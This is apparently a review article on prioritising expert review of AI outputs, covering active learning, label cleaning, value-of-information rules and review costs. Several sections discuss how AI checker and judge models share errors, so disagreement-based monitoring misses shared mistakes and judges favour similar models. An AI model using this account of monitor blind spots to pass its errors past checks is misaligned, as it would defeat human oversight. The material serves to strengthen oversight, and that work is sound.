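Goh and Mueller tested ActiveLab on sensor readings from a wall-following robot, with simulated annotators who were wrong 15% of the time, and on photographs that real people had labelled. The baselines included random selection, two uncertainty scores and disagreement among an ensemble of classifiers. In a third test, where every item already had a label and annotators were wrong 20% of the time, they also included a method that other researchers had designed for relabelling. ActiveLab produced more accurate classifiers than the baselines in all three tests, using the same number of labels.

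They also checked whether relabelling is worthwhile when there are plenty of new items to label. Classifiers trained with relabelling allowed were never less accurate than those trained by spending the whole budget on new items, and relabelling appeared vital once annotators were wrong more than 20% of the time. All these results concern the accuracy of the trained classifier, not how many wrong labels a reviewer would find per hour, which matters more to a team checking outputs.

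### Committees of AI systems

The members of a traditional committee are variants of one model. A team reviewing AI outputs can rarely retrain the system, but can use models from several developers. The team might ask several systems the same question and compare their answers, or have several checker models judge each output.

Vote entropy suits the first arrangement but works poorly for the second, because an output that every checker rejects has a vote entropy of zero, the same as one that every checker accepts. Ranking outputs by the number of checkers that reject them makes more sense for catching errors.

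*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a way to compare two models that takes less compute. A second model calculates the probability of each token in the first model's answer. If the probabilities are low, the program flags the answer for a person or a stronger model. The method is intended to catch wrong answers that the first model gives with certainty. Unusual but correct wording may also lower the probabilities, as it does with a model's own token probabilities.

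### What correlation does to three checkers

Suppose three checkers each miss 20% of wrong outputs. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of wrong outputs. If they all miss the same wrong outputs, 20% get through, and the second and third checkers add nothing.

Real checkers fall somewhere in between. Let ρ be the correlation between two checkers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of errors that two checkers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ both miss:

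both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With three checkers, the correlations between pairs are not quite enough to fix the answer. One common assumption is that some outputs are harder to judge than others, and that each has its own chance of fooling a checker. If those chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and each checker has miss rate p, then

all three miss = p × [p + (1 − p)ρ] × [p(1 − ρ) + 2ρ] / (1 + ρ)

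*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used this beta-binomial model to predict how often a majority of AI judges would be right, and its predictions were within two percentage points. For a miss rate of 20%, the two formulas give:

| Correlation between misses | Two checkers both miss | Three checkers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.25 | 8.0% | 4.2% |
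| 0.4 | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.7 | 15.2% | 13.1% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Even a modest correlation between checkers removes much of the benefit of using several. At a correlation of 0.4, three checkers miss more than eight times as many errors as three independent ones would.

Correlation between checkers does reduce false alarms. If each of three checkers also rejects 10% of correct outputs, and any rejection sends an output to an expert, independent checkers would send 27% of the correct outputs. Checkers that make identical mistakes would send only 10%. A team whose checkers are more independent will catch more errors but need a larger review budget.

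### How many errors language models share

Votes are least independent when they come from asking the same model several times. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the correlation between repeated votes on one test was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. One small Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with a single vote and 48.2% with five.

Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, because people and models alike choose some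 wrong answers more often than others. But a reviewer who relies on disagreement to find errors will miss the shared ones, whatever their cause.

The errors tend to be more similar among better models. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for the models' developer and, where known, their architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion from 130 models, using a measure called CAPA. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so CAPA subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

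CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

CAPA accounts for the probabilities the models give to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It rose with the models' accuracy even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

They also tested how similarity affects a model's judgment of other models. Nine judge models marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, and 67% of answers from a large Llama model. But the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%. A checker from the same family as the system under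 review may therefore accept too many of that system's errors.

The same problem appears on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

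### Using disagreement without trusting agreement

The Colombian benchmark shows that using several models to choose what an expert reads could prevent errors that a majority vote would make. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If an expert had reviewed every question on which the models disagreed, and had always been right, at most 1.6% of the answers would have been wrong. However, 15 models may disagree on a great many questions, all of which the expert would have to review.

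Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, provides figures for both sides of this trade-off. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most often chosen by 100 people. The panel's majority was right on 72% of 1,000 items:

| | Items | Error rate of the majority | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
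| Judges unanimous | 319 | 9.1% | 29 |
| Judges divided | 681 | 36.9% | 251 |

Reviewing every item the judges disagreed on would uncover about 90% of the errors, but it would mean reading 68% of the items. A random 68% would uncover about 68% of the errors, so disagreement is useful here but still leaves a lot of reading. Unanimous verdicts are also far less reliable than they would be if the judges' errors were independent, in which case only about 0.02% of those verdicts would have been wrong.

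Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation r, this is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 2.6. Changing the prompt made little difference, but having the judges reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

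Some of this may reflect the difficulty of the task. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" are defensible answers. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it was worth 2.0 on a test of choosing the better of two responses, where the correct answers were fixed. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have overtaken, so a team would need to repeat the calculation for its own judges.

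### Choosing the second model

Choosing checkers from different developers seems to help only a little. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The most highly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models miss the same errors. They had 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge whether claims were true, and they trained linear probes on the same models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The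 share varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a team would do better to measure the overlap on its own labelled outputs than to rely on the developer's name.

Accuracy can matter more than independence. By the formula for two checkers, if each misses 20% of errors and their correlation is 0.25, 8% of errors get past both. If each misses 10%, only 5.5% get past both, even with a correlation of 0.5. The experiments by Gorbett and colleagues show the same effect. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers, but the probes shared errors on 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the written answers, because they were right more often. So the growing similarity of better models does not make them worse checkers, though it makes their agreement less reassuring than their accuracy would suggest.

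A weak second model can even waste review time. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) scored AI reviewers on F1, which combines the share of real defects they found with the share of their flags that were right. The strongest reviewers from other model families scored about 32%, while lightweight ones scored 24% to 27%, no better than a baseline in which a model reviewed its own work. About 9% of the cross-model reviewers' false alarms seemed to come from differences in what the models had learned. In most of these, the reviewer wrongly said that a feature or tool mentioned by the other model did not exist.

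### Looking for errors on which models agree

Even a well-chosen pair of models makes many of the same errors. In the experiments with probes, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. Both probes made the other 60%, so a team that reviewed only disputed claims would have missed them.

A team can find some of these shared errors by asking each question in two opposite ways. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so the team can flag the pair without knowing which claim is false. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted, depending on the data set. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the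 true one, because their answers are consistent.

Gorbett and colleagues also took the claims that two probes had both accepted and trained a classifier to rank them by how likely they were to be false. On data similar to its training data, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. On one set of simple factual statements, reviewing the top-ranked tenth of the accepted claims would have found 78% of the false ones. A classifier that read only one model's activations did just as well, so the result did not depend on comparing the two models. A more accurate type of probe reached 0.90 on the same claims. On unfamiliar data sets, the ranking classifier's AUROC fell to about 0.65, so a team would need experts to label some accepted outputs from its own system before relying on such a ranking.

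## Is the most informative item also the one most likely to be wrong?

The most informative item is usually not the one most likely to be wrong. A label improves a model most on the kinds of items its training has not covered well, whereas a reviewer who wants to fix errors needs items whose current answer is wrong. Reviewers may also want to estimate how often a system errs, or to stop a harmful output before anyone acts on it. Each of these four aims requires a different order of review, so a team has to choose its aim before it can choose a selection rule.

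### Four aims and the items they favour

In the following invented example, two equally plausible versions of a checker model estimate the chance that each of four outputs is wrong. BALD measures, in bits, how much a reviewer's verdict should reveal about which version is right.

| Output | Two estimates of the chance of error | Average | BALD | Cost of an error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
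| Ambiguous summary | 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 | $10 | $5 |
| Unfamiliar kind of contract | 5%, 75% | 40% | 0.42 | $10 | $4 |
| Invoice with a wrong total | 95%, 95% | 95% | 0 | $10 | $9.50 |
| Command that deletes files | 10%, 10% | 10% | 0 | $1,000 | $100 |

A team that wants to improve the checker should review the contract, because only the verdict on the contract would favour one version over the other. A team that wants to correct as many outputs as possible should start with the invoice. A team that wants to prevent harm should start with the command, even though it is probably fine.

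Estimating the error rate requires drawing items at random with known probabilities, so reviewing them in a fixed order won't work. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) propose drawing each item with probability proportional to its expected loss, then weighting the results to correct for the unequal probabilities. If all errors count equally, the first draw picks the invoice 49% of the time, the summary 26%, the contract 21% and the command 5%. The summary comes second even though its BALD score is zero, because an ambiguous output adds to the error rate whether or not a model would learn anything from its label.

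Organisations often want one queue to serve several aims. *How Meta prioritizes content for review* (2024) lists three main factors that decide which posts Meta's reviewers see first: how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported. Many of those posts were harmless or minor, and many of the decisions on them did little to improve Meta's automatic systems. Meta says the newer order helps reviewers catch the most harmful posts first and improves those systems faster. Experiments on data cleaning give a better idea of when one order can serve two aims.

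### The active label cleaning score

The fullest comparison of correcting labels with improving a model comes from a group at Microsoft Research. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, set out to correct as many image labels as possible with a fixed number of new annotations. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the data set, errors included.
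2. Score every image by how strongly the classifier's prediction conflicts with the existing label.
3. Show the top image to one annotator after another until one label has more votes than any other, counting the original label as a vote.
4. Update the classifier from time to time with the new labels, and rescore the remaining images.

The score has two terms:

score = cross-entropy(existing label, prediction) − entropy(prediction)

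For an image with a single label, the cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to that label. It is high when the classifier finds the label implausible. The entropy is high when the classifier is unsure what the image shows. Here are three images that somebody has labelled "cat":

| Classifier's prediction | −ln p(cat) | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 0.05, dog 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
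| Cat 0.05, dog 0.50, deer 0.45 | 3.00 | 0.86 | 2.14 |
| Cat 0.50, dog 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

Annotators review the image that is probably a dog first and the image that could be either a cat or a dog last. Uncertainty sampling would put the ambiguous image before the probable dog, because it ranks images only by how unsure the classifier is, without using their existing labels.

The dog-or-deer image is just as likely to be mislabelled as the image that is probably a dog, but it scores lower because fixing it would probably take more new opinions. A clear error takes two, one to tie with the wrong label and one to outvote it. If annotators might say cat, dog or deer, it can take more opinions for one label to win. Subtracting the entropy therefore prioritises the corrections that should need fewer opinions.

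With only two possible labels, the subtraction does almost nothing. The score then simplifies to

score = (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / p)

which falls steadily as p rises from 0 to 0.5 and is negative above that. All the labels that the classifier considers probably wrong therefore keep the same order with or without the entropy term. Nor can ambiguity add much to the cost, since no image with two possible labels ever needs more than two new opinions. Bernhardt and colleagues found that the term had less effect on their two-label data and suspected that this was the reason.

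Researchers still compare labels with predictions. *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits* (2026) does this to decide which crowd-sourced labels pathologists should correct on electron-microscope images.

### How much reviewing the score saved

Bernhardt and colleagues simulated the whole process on two data sets. CIFAR10H has 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, each with about 51 labels from different people. NoisyCXR has 26,684 chest X-rays, labelled for signs of pneumonia. Most of its labelling errors come from a program that extracted diagnoses from medical records, and radiologists later reviewed the images. The simulation drew each new label at random according to how people had judged that image, so the simulated annotators could be wrong, especially about difficult images.

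About 13% of the X-ray labels and 15% of the photograph labels were wrong at the start. With an ordinary classifier, choosing items by the score took a third as many new annotations as random selection to reach 90% correct labels for the X-rays, and 40% as many for the photographs. Reaching 90% meant fixing only about a fifth of the X-ray errors and a third of the photograph errors. The advantage over random selection would probably shrink for a team that wanted to find nearly all the errors, because the ones that stand out most get fixed first.

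The score can be very precise when errors are common. In a test where 40% of the labels were wrong, annotators rechecked the top-ranked 10% of images. Of these, 97.5% were mislabeled when the errors were unrelated to the image, and 87% when the errors depended on what the image showed.

The same test illustrates why correcting items is a poor way to measure an error rate. The labels belonged to an evaluation set, which people use to measure a classifier's accuracy. In the version where errors depended on the image, two classifiers had true accuracies of 69.9% and 65.8%. Against the faulty labels they scored 45.9% and 46.5%, so the worse one looked better. Rechecking a tenth of the labels put the classifiers in the right order, but only barely, at 49.97% and 49.90%. Both scores were still at least 15 points too low.

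### Equal accuracy, fewer corrections

Bernhardt and colleagues compared correcting labels with improving a model by replacing their score with BALD and keeping the budget the same. They used 5,000 of the photographs, with 30% of the labels wrong, and relabelled about a third of the images.

| Labels used for training | Classifier's accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Before any relabelling | 64.1% |
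| After relabelling by the cleaning score | 68.4% |
| After relabelling by BALD | 68.3% |
| All labels correct | 73.6% |

The two rules improved the classifier equally, but BALD corrected far fewer labels, so each of its corrections presumably helped the classifier more. BALD favours images near the boundary between two classes, where a label gives the most information about where the boundary should be. But a plainly mislabelled image often lies well inside a class, surrounded by similar images with the right label.

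Most active learning experiments report only the accuracy of the trained model. This comparison suggests that we can learn little from such results about how many errors a rule would find. An AI team's checker could improve after a round of expert review even if the experts caught few of the bad outputs in the queue.

However, informative items need accurate labels. In *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, Forhad and Shi (2026) trained an active learner with an annotator who made a moderate number of mistakes. The learner was less accurate than one trained on randomly chosen items, because a wrong label does more damage on an item that strongly affects the model. Spending 20% of the same budget on relabelling helped the active learner, even when those items were chosen at random. It made very little difference to the learner trained on random items.

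### Splitting a budget between new labels and corrections

*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) examines how much of a labelling budget should go to second opinions. It compares several ways of dividing 12,000 annotations on language data, including labelling 12,000 examples once each and labelling 4,000 examples three times each and taking the majority. The paper's own method labels 10,000 examples once, trains a model on them, and collects two more labels for each of the 1,000 most suspicious examples. The best version, Large Loss, picks the examples that the model fits worst, stopping the training before the model starts to memorise the wrong labels. This criterion is essentially the first term of the active label cleaning score.

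The table gives average test scores over the models they trained, which ranged from a simple word-based model to one with 750 million parameters:

| Use of 12,000 annotations | Offensive language | Inference between sentences | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 examples, one label each | 81.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 28.6 |
| 4,000 examples, three labels each | 80.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
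| 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them relabelled | 81.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 29.2 |

Labelling everything three times was the worst choice on every task. Targeted relabelling beat labelling only new examples by just 0.1 to 0.7 points, which is mostly less than the variation between repeated runs, though the improvement appeared in 10 of the 11 combinations of model and task.

Relabelling helped only when it was targeted. A mid-sized model scored 57.4 on sentiment when Chen and colleagues relabelled targeted examples, 57.2 when they relabelled none, and 55.8 when they relabelled random ones. About 57% of the sentiment labels that Large Loss flagged were wrong. Of the splits they tried, the best was labelling 8,000 examples once and relabelling 2,000, which put a third of the budget into corrections.

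An AI team shouldn't adopt that fraction directly, because it maximises a trained model's accuracy without counting the value of each corrected item. The order of spending is more likely to apply. The method can find suspicious labels only after a large first round has produced a reasonable model. A team with no labelled outputs of its own is in the same position, and may need to spend much of its early review budget building a checker before targeted review works better than random review.

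### The checker must be independent of the writer

In label cleaning, people supply the labels and a classifier checks them. With AI outputs, the existing label is the system's own answer, and the predictions used to check it have to come from another model.

Suppose a team used the system's own probabilities instead, and the system always gave its most probable answer. The score could then never be positive, because entropy is the average of −ln p over all the possible answers and the most probable answer has the lowest −ln p. With two possible answers, an answer at 99% would score −0.05, one at 80% would score −0.28 and one at 50% would score 0. Reviewers would see the 99% answers before the 80% ones, which is the wrong order for finding errors. Kossen and colleagues make a related point about estimating error rates. A checker identical to the system can never disagree with it, so it can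 only show where the system is uncertain.

A separate model can also lose its independence if it trains on the errors it is supposed to find. On the photographs, the ordinary classifier reproduced 45.5% of the wrong labels in its training data, so it would have rated those labels as correct. Bernhardt and colleagues also tried a classifier that first learned from the images without any labels. It reproduced only 12.6% of the wrong labels and was slightly more accurate on new images. In a simulation that started with 30% of the labels wrong and did not update the classifiers during cleaning, using this classifier left 95% of the labels correct, compared with 91% for the ordinary one. By the same logic, a checker trained on an AI system's unreviewed outputs is likely to accept that system's recurring mistakes.

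Researchers have since tried both terms of the score on AI-written text. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* measures a second model's surprise at an answer, which corresponds to the cross-entropy term, and its entropy while reading the answer. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, surprise separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the model that wrote the answer. In the best case, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model checked answers from an OLMo model of the same size, Qwen's surprise scored 0.90 and OLMo's own entropy scored 0.50, no better than chance. The cross-entropy term therefore seems to work on text, though none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters and the figures may differ for stronger systems.

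### Should AI reviewers skip the ambiguous cases?

The case for subtracting entropy is much weaker for AI outputs. On trivia questions with a supporting passage, answers were more likely to be wrong when the second model was unsure. That model's entropy had an average AUROC of 0.74, the best of any signal that didn't require a model to write further answers. The active label cleaning score would subtract that entropy and move many of those wrong answers down the queue.

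Subtracting the entropy term made sense for images because several annotators voted on each one, and difficult images needed more votes. A team in which one expert reads each output once doesn't need extra votes, although ambiguous outputs may still take longer to read. Even for images, the benefit was small. In one simulation, including the term raised the final share of correct labels from 91.0% to 91.9%.

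The errors that the subtraction postpones could matter more. When 30% of the photograph labels were wrong, over a fifth of the errors were on images that people found difficult. The score ranks those images last, so a team with a small budget would never reach them. Meta does roughly the opposite, sending its reviewers "nuanced, novel and complex content" because people tend to judge it better than its software does. For AI outputs, it seems better to rank by the checker's surprise alone, and to set aside some expert time for ambiguous outputs that could do harm if misread.

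### Rare items and shared errors

A checker can also mistake an unusual item for a wrong one. *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks* (Khanal, Dai and colleagues, 2024) used photographs of eight skin conditions, some much rarer than others, and deliberately made 40% or 50% of the labels wrong. A standard training method that treats hard-to-fit images as mislabelled tended to overlook correctly labelled images of rare conditions, such as dermatofibroma, a skin growth.

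They also tested the method of Bernhardt and colleagues, adapted to a single annotator, and found that the classifier stopped improving no matter how many more labels the annotator cleaned. The method was not designed for such uneven data, so the test wasn't quite fair, but AI outputs are uneven too. A checker could flag correct but unconventional code as readily as a bug, and reviewers would then waste time on false alarms.

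Shared errors are harder to catch, because the score is low when the checker has learned the same mistake as the system. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss errors that follow a consistent pattern. When they made more than half the labels wrong and concentrated the errors between particular classes, such as dogs and cats, the ranking began to deteriorate towards random selection.

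Language models from different developers can have the same problem. When the Qwen model checked a Mistral model's answers to trivia questions that came with supporting passages, its surprise had an AUROC of only 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* attributes such failures to cases where the two models have similar gaps in their knowledge or nearly equal accuracy. In a more extreme case, Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

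Reviewers can find shared errors only by looking at outputs that the checker accepts. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that two probes had both accepted. Between 31% and 48% of the top tenth were false, depending on the data set, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection.

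## How should the stakes and the price of a review enter the choice?

A review is worthwhile when the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost. A model's uncertainty, or disagreement between models, helps estimate how likely an output is to be wrong, but not how much harm the error would do, whether a reviewer could prevent that harm, or how long the review would take.

### The break-even rule

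Suppose that an output is wrong with probability p. Let d be the detection rate, which is the probability that a reviewer who inspects a wrong output notices the error. Let L be the avoidable loss, meaning the harm that the team escapes if somebody notices the error in time. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, only the errors that the reviewer misses still do harm, so the expected loss is p × (1 − d) × L, plus the cost of the review, C. Reviewing is cheaper when

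p × d × L > C

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, gives an example in which checking every line of an AI's draft takes 27 minutes and an error that escapes loses ten hours (600 minutes). If a full check always finds the error, checking saves time on average when more than 27/600 = 4.5% of drafts contain one. If it found only 80% of errors, that threshold would rise to 5.6%. The experiment gave these times and the error rate to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which acted as the reviewer. At an error rate of 5%, where a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it lost an expected 30, the model checked every line in 54% of its reviews. Choosing the wrong option at that rate loses only three minutes on average.

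Reviewers can also introduce errors. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements, and recommends recording how often reviewers change output that was already correct. If 1% of outputs are wrong, each error costs $100 and reviewers catch 80% of errors, a review prevents an expected loss of $0.80. If reviewers also spoil 1% of the correct outputs, at $100 each, a review causes an expected loss of $0.99, so the team would do better to skip these reviews even if they were free.

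When the budget is fixed, the team should rank the outputs by expected loss avoided per hour:

priority = p × d × L / t

where t is the time the review takes. This ranking can go wrong if single reviews take up much of the budget. Suppose that ten hours are left, that a ten-hour audit would avoid an expected loss of $1,500, and that a one-hour check would avoid $200. The check has the higher value per hour, but doing it first leaves no time for the audit. Finding the best combination in such cases is what mathematicians call a knapsack problem. With hundreds of short reviews, the simple ranking comes very close to the best combination.

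### Value of information

The break-even rule assumes that the team releases every output it doesn't review. If the team can also withhold outputs automatically, it needs a more general measure, the value of information, which is the expected reduction in loss from learning the right answer before acting. To calculate it, the team takes the expected loss of the best action available now and subtracts the expected loss of acting after learning the answer.

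For example, suppose that releasing a wrong output costs $100, that withholding a correct one costs $20, and that reviewers are always right. A review then removes all of the expected loss, so it is worth whatever the better of the two automatic actions would have cost:

| Chance of error | Expected loss if released | Expected loss if withheld | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $19 | $5 |
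| 17% | $17 | $16.60 | $16.60 |
| 50% | $50 | $10 | $10 |
| 95% | $95 | $1 | $1 |

The most valuable output to review has a 17% chance of being wrong, even though another output is more suspicious and another is more uncertain. The output with a 95% chance of error hardly needs a reviewer, because the team should withhold it anyway. A team that can't withhold outputs, perhaps because customers are waiting for them, should use the second column and review the most suspicious output first.

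*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that must decide whether to ask the user a question before acting. The agent weighs how much it expects the answer to improve the result against the user's effort in answering. On four tasks, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules. It beat them by up to 1.36 points of utility when answering was assumed to take a lot of effort.

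How much it helps to predict what a reader will add depends on the stakes. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tests a score based on predictions of what a human reader is likely to answer, how that answer would change the probabilities, and how much better the resulting decision would be. The experiment covered 25 combinations of reader and task, with budgets for reviewing 5% to 50% of cases. Under one set of rewards for right and wrong decisions, the score beat a rule that considered the rewards but ignored what the reader might add. Under a second set, it led or tied at most budgets. Under a third, included as a negative control, it had no consistent advantage.

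### Guided Data Repair

Guided Data Repair, the system by Yakout and colleagues, uses value of information to rank its groups of suggested database fixes. It measures the loss from dirty data by how far the records break its rules. If the user confirms a suggestion, the system applies it and the number of violations may fall. If the user rejects it, the database and its loss stay as they were. Only the first outcome adds to the expected gain from reviewing a group:

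gain = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ × (Vᵢ − Vᵢⱼ) / Sᵢⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability that suggestion j is correct, and Vᵢ is the current number of violations of rule i. Applying suggestion j would change that number to Vᵢⱼ and leave Sᵢⱼ records that satisfy the rule. The weight wᵢ is the rule's importance. Yakout and colleagues set it to the share of records the rule applies to, but a business could base the weights on its own costs.

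In their example, four of eight customers have the ZIP code 46360, which belongs to Michigan City, Indiana. All four records break the rule for that code, three because they give the city as Westville and one because it has the wrong state. The system suggests changing the three cities to "Michigan City", and the probabilities that these changes are right are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The rule applies to four of the eight records, so its weight is 4/8. Each change would reduce the violations from four to three and leave one record that satisfies the rule, so the fraction is (4 − 3)/1 = 1. The expected gain is

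4/8 × (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 1.05

Before the user has given any answers, the system estimates the probabilities from how similarly the old and suggested values are spelled, assuming that a correct value usually resembles the error it replaces. Later, it uses the predictions of a model trained on the user's answers.

The system chooses groups for their effect on the database. Within a group, the user first sees the suggestions with the highest vote entropy, because answers to those should improve the model most. Once the model's predictions look good enough, the user can let it decide the rest of the group.

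A team reviewing AI outputs would have to change the formula in two ways. First, pⱼ should be the probability of an error. The formula favours suggestions that are probably right because a record stays dirty until somebody confirms a fix, whereas most AI outputs take effect unless somebody stops them. Second, the formula should account for the time a review takes. A group of 30 suggestions, each with a 10% chance of being right and the same weight and effect as those above, would score 1.5. It would rank ahead of the group where three checks should produce about two repairs, even though the user would have to check 30 records to make about three.

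### How well Guided Data Repair worked

Yakout and colleagues used two data sets of about 20,000 records each. One covered emergency-room visits at 74 hospitals and contained real errors, which they had corrected by hand to obtain the true values. The other was a standard data set about adults' work and income, into which they inserted random errors. They simulated the user's answers by looking up the true values, so every answer was right.

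The first experiment tested the ranking of groups without a model to take over any decisions. On the hospital data, ranking by expected gain improved the database much faster than reviewing the largest groups first or choosing groups at random. On the income data, the advantage was smaller because the groups were similar in size and most of the suggestions were correct, so any order worked fairly well.

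With the model making some of the decisions, the full system achieved about 90% of the possible improvement in the hospital data at 20% effort, and 94% in the income data at 30% effort. Effort is the number of suggestions the user checked, as a percentage of the records that broke a rule at the start. In both cases the user checked about 1,000 suggestions. An automatic repair method that involved no user improved the data only as much as the full system did at about 10% effort.

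Active learning without the groups or the expected gains did worse. On the hospital data, it kept up until about 70% of the improvement had been made, then fell behind. It eventually did worse than even a version that ranked groups by expected gain but picked suggestions at random within each group. Active learning did even worse on the income data, because the errors were placed at random and gave the model few patterns to learn. Real errors often have such patterns. For example, records for some hospitals on the boundary between two ZIP codes often had the wrong one.

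The measure of improvement counts broken rules, so it would miss a false value that breaks none. The model's decisions also introduced some mistakes. For very critical data, Yakout and colleagues recommend having the user check every suggestion. This takes longer, but if the user is always right, it removes all the errors that the rules expose.

In the data-cleaning method, users had to check fewer suggestions from groups with a higher expected gain, and none from the group with the highest. This makes sense when a high gain means that the suggestions are probably correct. The same rule would be risky for AI outputs, because a high score may instead mean that errors would have serious consequences, and then the group with the highest score needs the most checking.

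### Pricing reviews by the hour

Many experiments count the items reviewed, but a team pays for reviewers' time. Settles, Craven and Friedland (2008), in *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs*, found that labelling time can vary a great deal between items and between people. Needing fewer labels therefore doesn't guarantee less work. The paper also reports that a model could sometimes predict labelling times accurately. A team would need such predictions to rank items by value per hour.

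Whether experts should review long or short outputs first can depend on how much time each takes to review. Suppose that a long report has a 30% chance of containing an error and takes 30 minutes to review, while a short answer has a 5% chance and takes two minutes. If errors in the two are equally harmful and equally easy to spot, reviewing short answers catches 1.5 errors an hour and reviewing reports catches 0.6, even though a ranking by probability of error would put every report first.

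Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, modeled the hours people spend marking words as nouns, verbs and so on. By that model, active learning reached 96.5% accuracy on a standard collection of English text with 77% fewer hours than random selection. The best selection method depended on how they measured cost. A team comparing selection rules should therefore record how long each review takes, or it may choose a rule that finds more errors per item but fewer per day.

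### Errors that reviewers can fix

Noticing an error doesn't help much if the reviewer can't do anything about it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, therefore rank AI answers by

review value = risk × fixability × impact / cost

where fixability depends on whether the available evidence shows clearly what the correction should be. A wrong number that somebody can look up in a table scores 1. An answer that overstates how widely a finding applies scores 0.09, because the evidence may show that the claim is too broad without showing how to reword it.

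One experiment compared ranking answers by risk alone with ranking them by review value. It used 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong, and a budget of 144 reviews. Both rankings selected wrong answers almost every time, but only about 43 of the errors selected by risk could be fixed from the evidence, compared with about 102 of those selected by review value.

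Park and colleagues found that ranking by review value fixed more errors than ranking by risk, but left more harm when they weighted the remaining errors by severity. In one run, the review-value queue included 56 of the 60 wrong numbers and none of the 60 overstated claims, even though the researchers had rated overstated claims twice as severe.

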